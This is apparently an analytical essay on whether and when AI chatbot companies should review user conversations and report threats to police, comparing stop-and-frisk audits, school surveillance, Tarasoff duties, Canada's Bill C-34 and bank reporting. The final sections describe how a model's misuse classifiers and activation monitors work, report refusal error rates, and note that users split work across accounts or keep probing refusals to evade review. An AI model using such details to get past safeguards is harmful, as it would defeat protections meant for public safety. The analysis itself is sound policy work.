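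That is the strongest evidence against a low threshold, because it directly counters the deterrence argument. But it doesn't fit perfectly with the research on weapons. A suspicious bulge was one of the three useful signs in Goel and colleagues' points system, whereas MacDonald and colleagues counted it as general suspicion. Some stops may therefore be effective at finding weapons without noticeably reducing crime.

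Judge Scheindlin declined to consider whether New York's stops reduced crime, because the police may not use an unconstitutional method even if it works. A chatbot company has more freedom to weigh benefits against harms, so it has more reason to find out what they are.

### Twelve years of outside checks

Scheindlin also ordered the appointment of an independent monitor, who still audits the police. Denerstein's *Thirty-Second Report* (2026) examined 405 stops from the last three months of 2025 and judged 91 percent of them lawful, along with 76 percent of frisks and 75 percent of searches. Of the lawful stops, 38 percent ended in an arrest, compared with 5 percent of the unlawful ones. Auditors may be more lenient about a stop when they know an arrest followed, but the gap is large.

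The results depended heavily on how the stop began.

| What led to the stop | Stops judged lawful | Lawful stops that ended in arrest |
|---|---|---|
| A call to the city's 911 or 311 lines | 95% | 50% |
| A witness or complainant speaking to an officer | 100% | 52% |
| The officer's own observations | 83% | 18% |

Chatbot screening resembles the last row because nobody has complained about the user when the software flags a conversation. If the supervisor had told the company that Martin was threatening him, the company would have had a source besides the text.

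NYPD supervisors caught few of the unlawful stops. They found 2 percent of the audited stops unlawful, while the monitor found 9 percent. The department's quality assurance section, which is separate from the officers' commanders, found 6 percent. According to the NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026), supervisors rejected 1 percent of stops in the first half of 2025, while the monitor rejected 11 percent.

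Specialised patrol units did worse than the citywide sample. Amsterdam News (2026) reports that 83 percent of their stops and 62 percent of their searches were lawful in 2025, against a target of 85 percent for each. The NYPD Monitor also estimates that officers failed to properly report more than 5,500 stops that year, or 18 percent of the total, and an audit based on officers' reports can't assess stops they never wrote up.

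### Software that reads pupils' messages

School monitoring is closer to chat screening than police stops are, because software scans private text and people decide what to do about it. Thousands of US school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to search pupils' school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

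About a third of the alerts therefore concerned something that staff thought worth attention, a far higher share than for the invented chatbot company's software. These alerts didn't necessarily involve a threat to anyone's life. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it had detected 50 in the same ten months, they would make up about 4 percent of the alerts.

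That may be a good trade if an alert leads only to a quiet talk with a counsellor, because saving a child's life is worth many needless conversations. One member of the school board defended the software as a "trade for the greater good". Educators elsewhere also say that monitoring has saved lives, and their accounts deserve some weight because staff may know a pupil well enough to tell a crisis from a bad mood. But detecting a threat doesn't prove that a death was prevented, and nobody has shown how many of these pupils would have got help anyway from a friend, parent or teacher.

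The balance of benefit and harm is much worse when a school or a company calls the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her, kept her in a cell overnight and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment", but Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little room to consider the context.

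In Florida, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software, not a school's, found the comment, and the company alerted the FBI. Police arrested her at school within hours. Snapchat's alert was a referral in the same sense as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

In Arizona, a boy was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade on his school laptop. He typed and deleted several jokes, including one in mock gangster slang about shooting up the school unless he got a better mark, which he read aloud to his mother. He never sent or saved it. According to Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, the principal called within an hour, and the school suspended him even though his mother explained that it was a joke. His family has sued. Dunn argues that by deleting the line, the boy showed exactly the restraint that schools should want. A school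 might reply that someone planning an attack would delete it too, so the deletion is weak evidence either way.

The boy's draft is closer to a chatbot message than a group chat threat would be, because he wasn't writing to anyone he wanted to frighten. His case also suggests that speed can prevent a fair review. An hour is long enough to find out whether a boy has a gun or a disciplinary record, but the school suspended him even though it already had his mother's explanation.

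Monitoring meant to help can also do harm. In Polk County, Florida, officers said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been close to suicide. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and don't find them helpful. Nobody can tell how many of the hospitalisations were mistakes without knowing what the doctors found.

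### Mistakes that nobody sees

These records offer some guidance for AI chats. They show that staff can stretch a respectable written standard to cover almost anything, and that acting on the weakest cases may add very little safety. They also show that the response to an alert can matter as much as its accuracy. Lawrence and the Tennessee school both used Gaggle, but the Lawrence photography student who had to explain a picture to the principal suffered much less than the Tennessee girl who spent a night in a cell.

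These numbers can't be applied to chatbot users, because real cases are much rarer among them than weapons were among the people New York officers chose to stop, and a reviewer can't search someone to confirm a suspicion. OpenAI also made only 200 referrals in a quarter, compared with 686,000 stops in New York in 2011, so the evidence about mass stops is more relevant to how many chats a company's staff should read than to how many users it should report.

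Reading a chat also affects people differently from stopping them. Scheindlin called every stop "a demeaning and humiliating experience", describing an encounter that happens in public, often with an officer's hands on the person's body. A user whose chat is opened and dismissed feels nothing because he doesn't know about it, but that also means the review can't deter him the way a street stop might. A man who expects officers to search him may leave his knife at home, but he can evade a chat review just by not writing about the knife, which leaves the company without a warning.

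The same invisibility makes mistakes harder to correct. In Lawrence, the software deleted photographs that it had wrongly identified as nudity, but some students had copies on their own devices and could prove the mistake. The district later changed the settings. Reporters could count the false alarms only because Kansas law gives the public access to school records, and getting those records took some effort. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal costs because it had held back documents about its switch from Gaggle to another monitoring service. The students' main complaint, about surveillance, is due to go before a jury in January 2027.

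AI companies aren't subject to such records laws, and users can't challenge a review of their chats if they never hear about it. In New York, people knew that officers had stopped them, officers had to fill in forms, and lawyers could use both the people's accounts and the forms in court. It still took years to establish that hundreds of thousands of stops had been unjustified. Only an AI company can count the chats that its staff read for poor reasons. If it leaves that job to the reviewers' own managers, they will probably approve nearly everything, as police supervisors did in New York.

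## Should the law oblige AI companies to report threats?

AI companies decide which threats to report, and outsiders can rarely check whether they decided well. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, politicians and lawyers proposed limiting that discretion. Critics answered that companies with a legal duty to report would protect themselves by reporting huge numbers of harmless people. Banks and websites have had similar duties for decades, so there is some evidence about how likely such over-reporting is.

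### A therapist's duty to protect

Most arguments for a duty to report start from a killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The officers found him rational, made him promise to avoid her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

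Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect other people once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit a warning but do not require one. California therapists can meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police and the intended victim.

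The clinicians in Tarasoff did report Poddar to the police, which people who cite the case in favour of reporting chats tend to forget. The police misjudged him, and nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff, the woman he later killed. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act lets a US chatbot company tell the police about Martin, but it doesn't let the company tell his supervisor. Imposing a true Tarasoff duty on chatbot companies would therefore require a change to that Act.

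The words "should have determined" are also a problem. They make a therapist responsible for a danger she carelessly overlooked, which is reasonable when she has a few dozen patients and sees each of them in person. Applied to a company with a billion users, the same standard would come close to requiring it to search everyone's chats.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, therefore wants a narrower duty. It would arise only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, so a company would not be liable for a chat that nobody had read. Lior (2026) suggested in Fortune that the duty could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. She thinks it is easier to justify for software companies than for therapists, because software users have weaker claims to confidentiality than patients do. That is a poor argument. Users have little protection now mainly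 because legislators haven't given them more, and many confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist.

Lior is more persuasive about the difficulties. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's moderators usually have less training. A chat often doesn't name a victim, so it is unclear whom the company would have to protect. Like de Mello Barreto, she worries that a broad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring. She expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but they would first have to decide that the company should have been monitoring chats, which US law has so far avoided requiring.

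She calls the OpenAI case "relatively straightforward" because software flagged the account and people reviewed it. But this proves only that employees knew what Van Rootselaar had written. They disagreed about whether she was dangerous. A court applying Lior's duty would have to settle the same disagreement, and knowing how the case ended would make that harder.

It is also unclear whether the original duty saves lives. In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted different versions of the rule. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients hide violent thoughts or therapists avoid patients who have them. The estimate is shaky because states differ in many other ways and nobody can observe the confessions patients decided not to make. Still, it is a reason not to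 assume that a duty to report does any good.

### What Canadians proposed after the shooting

Two weeks after the attack, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked the federal government to set a threshold at which AI companies must call the police. He argued that a clear rule would also protect the companies, which could answer any privacy complaint by saying they were "just following the law", according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Canada's main privacy statute for businesses already allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, if the company then tells the person whose information it disclosed. Eby's rule would therefore matter most in cases that fall short of an emergency.

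He did not say how strong the evidence should be. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that he supported a consistent national threshold covering people who are plotting and threatening violence. Few people plot a killing, but many type threats when angry, and a rule that covered every threat would have sent Martin's name to the police on Tuesday night.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thought a reporting rule should be considered but warned that it would be hard to write. She told paNOW that if a company has real concerns about people's safety, the police should investigate even when the threat isn't imminent. OpenAI's standard in June 2025 was stricter in that respect, because it required an imminent threat. But she also said the police lack the capacity to receive every possible suspicion. The federal government considered a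 duty to report to the police in 2021 and abandoned it after strong opposition.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, opposes any legal duty for AI companies to report threats. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he compares the proposal with existing Canadian duties on doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that notice suspicious payments and internet companies that find child abuse material. He considers AI companies different because they would have to predict what someone will do from fragments of text alone. A professional threat assessment also draws on a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. The police, unlike OpenAI, knew about the guns and the mental health crises in Van Rootselaar's home.

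Diab is right about context, but his point can also support reporting. If the police have information the company lacks, that is a reason to let them see what the company has. It would be a decisive reason if they received a dozen reports a year. Diab's stronger argument is that when they receive thousands, an officer has to spend time comparing each one with local records.

Diab also considers a compromise in which companies report to an independent body of trained assessors, who pass on only the serious cases. He accepts that this could reduce over-reporting and make somebody clearly accountable, but he is still unconvinced because the assessors would depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and would work from the same fragments of text. He prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with each company. In March 2026, OpenAI promised the federal government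 a direct line to the RCMP and a second look at past cases under its new criteria, which O'Leary's letter the month before had not included. But a company can abandon a voluntary standard whenever it likes, and a company with no such agreement isn't bound by anything.

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University advised ministers at the height of the scandal. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), they warned against starting with compulsory reports, because these would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that might breach Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also argued that reporting is a last resort and does nothing about how companies design chatbots. Owen and Hayes saw some merit in OpenAI's fear that unannounced police visits could harm young people, but they objected to a company making that trade-off alone and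 wanted a regulator to set the conditions and thresholds in public.

Michael Geist, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, warns that a reporting standard for chatbots would presumably reach virtually all written expression, because technology companies now handle almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and stored documents (Geist, 2026). He would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it. That is fairer than judging it by the outcome, but it works only if someone outside the company knows what the process is.

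### What Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June 2026, the federal government proposed a bill covering social media and chatbots. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would not require chatbot companies to tell the police about anyone who threatens violence. Instead, it would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company *should* notify the RCMP, what information it should send and how.

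The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a low standard, since Canada's Supreme Court explained in *Chehil* that reasonable grounds to suspect mean a reasonable possibility. The bill adds further uncertainty because a company would need to suspect only a *risk* that someone will attack. It mentions neither imminence nor an identifiable victim. But the phrase defines which cases the guidelines would cover, and the Commission could advise companies to report only some of them. The Commission must also take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

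The proposals differ widely in how they would treat Martin's messages. The last two columns give one interpretation of each standard, and reasonable people could disagree with several entries.

| Proposal | Evidence required | Binding? | Tuesday: the outburst alone | Saturday: the rifle and the late shift too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's duty, extended to chatbots | A serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
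| Lior's narrow duty | A flag, a human review and a serious, credible threat | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| Eby's national threshold | Plotting or threatening violence; no stated level of proof | Yes | Possibly | Probably |
| Laidlaw's suggestion | Real concern for people's safety, even if nothing is imminent | Yes, if Parliament can draft it narrowly | Probably not | Probably |
| Bill C-34's guidelines | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No | Possibly | Yes, unless the Commission narrows them |

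The bill's binding rules on thresholds require disclosure. Each large chatbot company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that sets out its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police. The plan would also have to state how many notifications the company made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria could comply by saying so, though few would want to publish that.

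The company must publish a shorter version of the plan that leaves out the circumstances of its reports to the police and anything that could prejudice an investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets. The public would still learn more about OpenAI's referrals than the company now discloses. The plan doesn't have to include how many users the staff investigated and chose not to report, or what the police found, although regulations could add both. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission could also order companies to give accredited researchers access to data behind the plans.

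Another provision applies before anyone considers contacting the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. In an Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects that a company can't find such messages without examining all the lawful ones, and that the crisis service could be the RCMP.

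Neilson is right that software would have to assess every message, even though the bill states that companies needn't search proactively for harmful content. But the chatbot already processes each message to answer it, and it can end a conversation without any employee reading it. The second part of his objection misdescribes the provision, which refers the user to the service without sending the conversation to anyone.

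His worry about incentives is more serious. Osler puts the maximum administrative penalty at 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. Ignoring a guideline doesn't in itself break the Act, so these penalties shouldn't apply directly to a failure to call the police, but a company's nervous lawyers may not rely on that. The bill also lets regulations require further "measures" when a user expresses an intention to kill, and a future government might try to use that power to make reporting compulsory. A company could respond that Parliament dealt with police reports separately and chose guidelines for them.

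The bill also gives chatbot conversations less privacy than private messages. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that, to protect privacy, the bill excludes private messaging. This exclusion covers messages on social media and other online services but not chatbot conversations, which may be more private than anything the user would send to a friend.

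None of this is law yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes several days of debate in October, after which the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings. By 5 December, only one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech.

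The guidelines on police reports would take even longer. An opposition member, citing government estimates, told the House that the Commission might need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue regulations or guidance. If the bill passed in early 2027, companies might have to wait until 2028 to learn when they should notify the RCMP.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but thought it fell short, according to *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for what AI does, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

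US states have also been regulating chatbots, mostly to address dangers other than threats to other people. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, lists the common themes of their laws: telling users they are talking to software, protecting children, preventing emotional dependence and intervening when someone may harm themselves. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to have safety protocols and refer minors in crisis to help. Sookman's list doesn't include a duty to tell the police about a threat to somebody else.

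### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts could create a duty to report before any legislature does. OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to notify the police about Van Rootselaar. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reported in June that it was uncertain whether the company owed such a duty under existing law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure in April.

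An apology doesn't establish liability. In a negligence case, the families would have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. Canadian courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's violence or recklessness. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman injured by a guest who drove away drunk. The families could answer that OpenAI, unlike a party host, had employees whose job was to look for violent users and who had read this user's messages.

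Causation may be just as difficult to establish. OpenAI could argue that the police already knew about the household and that one more report, eight months before the attack, would have changed nothing. The families would need evidence about what officers would probably have done with that report.

A US court could impose a similar duty by extending *Tarasoff*, which began as a judge-made rule. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes it as legally plausible that courts would apply the rule to AI programs that patients use for therapy. Applying it to a general-purpose chatbot would require stretching the rule further.

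Other lawsuits against AI companies use the phrase "failure to warn" in a different sense. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that the chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. His claim rests on product liability and negligence. In product liability, a failure to warn usually means that the maker didn't tell customers about the product's dangers. Lior thinks the case could also support a Tarasoff claim, because Google's systems allegedly flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without the company ever restricting it. The allegation is disturbing, but the flags may all have been based on the same evidence.

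Bill C-34 might influence such cases even though, as Sookman observes, it creates no general right to sue. Canadian courts can treat breach of a statute as evidence of negligence, and a bereaved family's lawyer would surely make the same argument about breach of an official guideline. If judges accepted that argument, a guideline that companies "should notify" would gradually become a requirement.

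### Millions of reports from banks

AI companies have more in common with banks than Diab allows. A bank that sees a man deposit $9,000 in cash doesn't know whether he got it by selling drugs or a car. It has to infer a crime from incomplete evidence, as a chatbot company would.

US regulations require a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money is linked to crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over its reports and forbids it to tell the customer about them. According to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day.

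Whether investigators use banks' reports depends on what counts as use. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had a reason to publicise a low figure.

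The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, got a much more favourable result in 2020. It surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both figures can be true because investigators search the reports by name, so nearly every detective may find the database useful even if nobody ever opens most of the reports.

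Unlike bank reports, reports of threats have to be read at once. A bank's report can help to convict a money launderer even after lying unread for three years, but a report that Martin plans to go to the warehouse on Saturday is useless on Monday. So the value detectives place on the bank database doesn't show that the police could cope with millions of urgent warnings. A permanent, searchable archive of people's violent thoughts would also be far more intrusive than a list of odd payments.

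Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, is an intermediary like the one Diab considers. Businesses report to it when they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" money laundering, the same phrase used in Bill C-34. In 2022–23 it received more than half a million suspicious transaction reports and passed about 2,100 sets of intelligence to the police and other agencies. One set can draw on many reports, so the ratio isn't an error rate. FINTRAC spares the police from reading every report, but it hasn't stopped businesses from sending so many.

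### Why banks file so many reports

The economist Előd Takáts (2011) explained why banks file so many reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. Banks risk a large fine if they miss a money launderer but lose almost nothing if they report an honest customer. So as fines rise, banks report weaker cases, and the authorities find it harder to pick out the strong ones. Takáts found that US data fitted this account. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

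The formula for thresholds shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, and that failing to file one on a real criminal exposes it to a $1 million penalty. Its best policy is to report any customer whose chance of being a criminal is above 500 divided by 1,000,500, or about 0.05 percent. Changing the legal wording from "suspects" to "believes" won't change that policy much if the penalties stay the same. The calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers because the bank doesn't bear it.

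An AI company would face the same temptation, but a company that values its reputation for privacy also has some reason to hold back. Users may leave a chatbot if the company behind it often calls the police, whereas bank customers rarely find out about a report. That concern probably doesn't outweigh the threat of a penalty of 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or of a lawsuit by the families of eight dead people.

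### Reports of child abuse images

The duty to report child sexual abuse material should be easier to carry out well, since a reviewer who opens an image can often see the crime. But the volume is enormous. The US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because a change let companies combine related reports.

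Researchers at Stanford, including Shelby Grossman and Riana Pfefferkorn, interviewed 66 people at technology companies, the clearing house, police forces and elsewhere for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Officers told them that they couldn't keep up with the reports and, worse, couldn't tell which to open first. Two reports may look alike even though only one leads to a man who is abusing a child. Many companies left out information that would have helped the police choose, or failed to mark an image as a meme that people were sharing out of outrage or bad humour. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 percent.

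Police in Europe, who receive many of these reports through the clearing house, have published figures on how many are of no use to them.

| Country | What the police found |
|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | Of 205,728 reports, 99,375 (48 percent) were not criminally relevant under German law |
| Switzerland | The federal police have put the irrelevant share at about 80 percent |
| Ireland, 2020 | Of 4,192 reports, 852 (20 percent) proved to contain abuse material and 471 (11 percent) were outright false alarms |

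These figures are not directly comparable because each country counts differently. A report can be irrelevant in Germany because the image is legal there, even if the company made no mistake. In Ireland, many reports were neither confirmed abuse material nor false alarms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the Irish figures, also found that the police had kept data on people whose images turned out to be innocent.

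If around half or more of the reports are useless when the company is supposed to have *actual knowledge* of a violation, a duty to report threats on suspicion would almost certainly produce an even larger share of useless reports.

### Is volume the price of catching rare attackers?

Supporters of these schemes accept most of the figures but draw a different conclusion. Some of the millions of reports have led the police to children in real danger. If 95 percent of reports produce nothing useful and the rest stop a rapist or a killer, supporters consider the waste worthwhile.

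Investigators at the invented company with 1,000 attackers among its users ended up reporting 576 attackers and 240 harmless people. Suppose a new law made the company report everyone still under suspicion after the first human review, without waiting for an in-depth investigation. It would then report 720 attackers and 12,000 harmless people. That is 144 more attackers and 11,760 more harmless people, or about 82 more harmless people reported for each extra attacker.

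Many people would accept 82 needless reports to prevent a massacre if each one led only to an awkward conversation on the doorstep. The answer is less obvious if some end as the Tennessee case did, with a 13-year-old in a cell.

But the calculation assumes that the police can follow up every report properly. Suppose they have enough officers to investigate only 1,000. Under the old rule, they could investigate all 816 reports and reach the 576 attackers among them. Under the new one, they would receive 12,720 reports, and if they could not tell which were serious, the 1,000 they investigated would include only about 57 attackers, a tenth as many as before.

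Real officers would do better than chance, since they could check each name against gun records and earlier calls. This is Laidlaw's point about capacity, and it is why the Stanford interviews matter. The officers interviewed had the images, the law and years of practice, and they still struggled to put the urgent reports first. The argument for accepting a high volume of reports therefore holds only up to the number the police can sort in time, which nobody has published for threats.

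### A duty that needn't flood the police

A better reply to the critics is that the bank and image schemes are badly designed for reporting threats, and a narrower duty would produce far fewer reports. OpenAI made only about 200 referrals in three months under its own criteria. If the law required every large chatbot company to apply similar criteria, they might make a few thousand referrals a year worldwide, which the police could probably manage.

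The number would stay low only if the law also dealt with the incentive that Takáts described. Protecting companies that report in good faith, as US law does for banks, makes matters worse by itself, because it removes one of the few reasons not to file a needless report. The law also has to protect companies that decide in good faith not to report. If a reviewer reads Martin's messages, records sensible reasons for thinking him harmless and turns out to be wrong, the company should be as safe from penalties as if she had reported him by mistake. The regulator could then punish companies that had no process for these decisions or ignored it, which is close to Geist's test.

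Lior's version usefully limits the duty to cases that a person has reviewed. It would be safer to also base the duty on what the reviewer actually concluded. A company would have to tell the police if its own staff decided that a user was about to kill someone, but it would not be liable just because a jury later thought they should have reached that conclusion. This would put less pressure on careless companies, and a cynical company could train its reviewers to avoid reaching that conclusion. Outside audits of dismissed cases would be the obvious check.

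Such a duty would help to a limited extent. It would change little for companies such as OpenAI that already report imminent threats. It would mostly affect companies that say only that they *may* share information in their policies, and it would forbid any company to keep quiet about a murder plot to avoid bad publicity.

Van Rootselaar's case is the families' best argument for a duty to report, but a duty that depends on the company's own conclusion probably would not have applied to the first account, because it would have left OpenAI free to do what it did. To require a report in June 2025, the law would need a broader duty, with a threshold closer to Bill C-34's suspicion of a risk. Rules of that kind, with penalties attached, have led banks to file millions of reports.

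For that reason, Canada's decision to begin with guidelines and published numbers is more defensible than Sharma's disappointment suggests. It won't compel companies to report someone like Van Rootselaar, but it would show for the first time how many people they report and by what criteria. If the regulations also required figures for dismissed cases and police outcomes, Parliament could estimate how many reports a binding rule would produce before passing one.

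## Should the threshold change with the kind of harm?

OpenAI's published test for calling the police is the same for a user who may shoot one person as for a user who may release a deadly virus. Many people would want the company to report the second user on weaker evidence. The cost formula supports them, because the probability needed to justify acting falls as the harm the company can prevent grows.

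The invented company needed a 33 percent chance of being right before it called the police. If a biological attack were 100,000 times as bad as the attacks in that example, the company could call them with a chance of only one in 200,000. *Florida v. J.L.* also left open the possibility of treating a bomb differently from a gun.

But the same arithmetic also lowers the threshold for reading chats, to about one in 200 million. If the company believed that seven of its 1.2 billion users were planning such an attack, the formula would let staff read everybody's conversations, even if none had been flagged. Nobody can show whether the true number is seven or none. The size of the disaster is also a guess, so anyone who wanted to read more chats could justify it by assuming a worse one.

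The threshold therefore can't depend on severity alone. The formula has no fixed minimum, but the Canadian rule that suspicion must rest on something this particular person did could provide one.

De Mello Barreto also limits the argument by restricting what the state may do with the results. If governments require AI companies to monitor users, the requirement should focus on catastrophic misuse, chiefly biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Possible safeguards include scanning only for signs defined in advance, deleting the data after a set period, and forbidding the police to use the data for anything else, even if they find evidence of another crime. Without that last rule, police could bring a drugs charge using a search that the public accepted because of the risk of pandemics.

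### Refusing an answer without accusing anyone

The company can't take away Martin's rifle, but it can stop its chatbot from helping someone with a weapon. It can refuse that help on very little evidence, because a refusal hurts a harmless user much less than a visit from the police would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation involves potentially dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In some higher-risk uses, other software monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check runs.

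Up to this point, no employee has read the chat. If an account crosses a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it more deeply with software and sometimes have a person look at it. Signs of malicious intent and a pattern of requests that move towards something harmful both count against the user. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, withdraw advanced features or ban the user.

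The most severe measure the card lists against accounts is a ban, so for referrals users have only the company's general test of imminent and credible risk. Anthropic is no more precise about when it shares intelligence about misuse.

OpenAI is bringing a similar approach to violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. The company is also working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18, even without warning signs, so a teenager who asks an innocent question will get a less detailed answer.

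### How much does a refusal prove?

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested how well OpenAI's safeguards separate harmful biology requests from harmless ones. The first two rows below give its results for GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The third row adds an invented assumption that one in 10,000 people who ask such questions is dangerous and that each asks once.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
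|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 1% | 4.7% |
| Share of refused users who are dangerous | about 1 in 150 | about 1 in 570 |

The newer model refuses more harmful requests, but it also refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. A refusal from Astra is therefore weaker evidence against the user. This trade-off may be sensible if the only consequence is a missing answer, but it would be a bad one if the company also counted every refusal against the user, because a stricter filter would then put far more harmless people under suspicion.

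Even one in 570 is probably too high for this invented population, because the test classifies requests rather than people. A virologist may have a good reason to ask something that SecureBio thinks a chatbot should refuse.

OpenAI's own tests of the model without its separate monitors found a lower error rate. Astra wrongly refused 2.2 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1 percent for its predecessor. The company tests the monitors on deliberately difficult cases, some of them artificial, so the results are a poor guide to flags in ordinary traffic.

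### Slow plots and the word "imminent"

The argument for acting on weak evidence is strongest when waiting would be disastrous, but even with biological weapons, the company can often wait a little. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one of its safeguards. While the model refuses, reviewers can see whether the user drops the subject, explains a legitimate project or keeps trying to get around the refusal.

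A cyberattack may leave less time to respond. In one of OpenAI's supervised tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, with no expert guiding its research. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but the model adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. A user can also spread the work over several accounts, so that each request looks harmless to a reviewer.

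Requiring that harm be imminent before referring a user to the police is also a problem when plots develop slowly. Someone who has spent months trying to make a pathogen may be extremely dangerous without being close to using it, and by the time an attack is imminent, the police may be too late. For such harms, a company could reasonably drop that requirement but still insist on strong evidence that the user intends to hurt people. The emergency exception in US law seems to allow this, as long as the company believes that disclosure can't wait.

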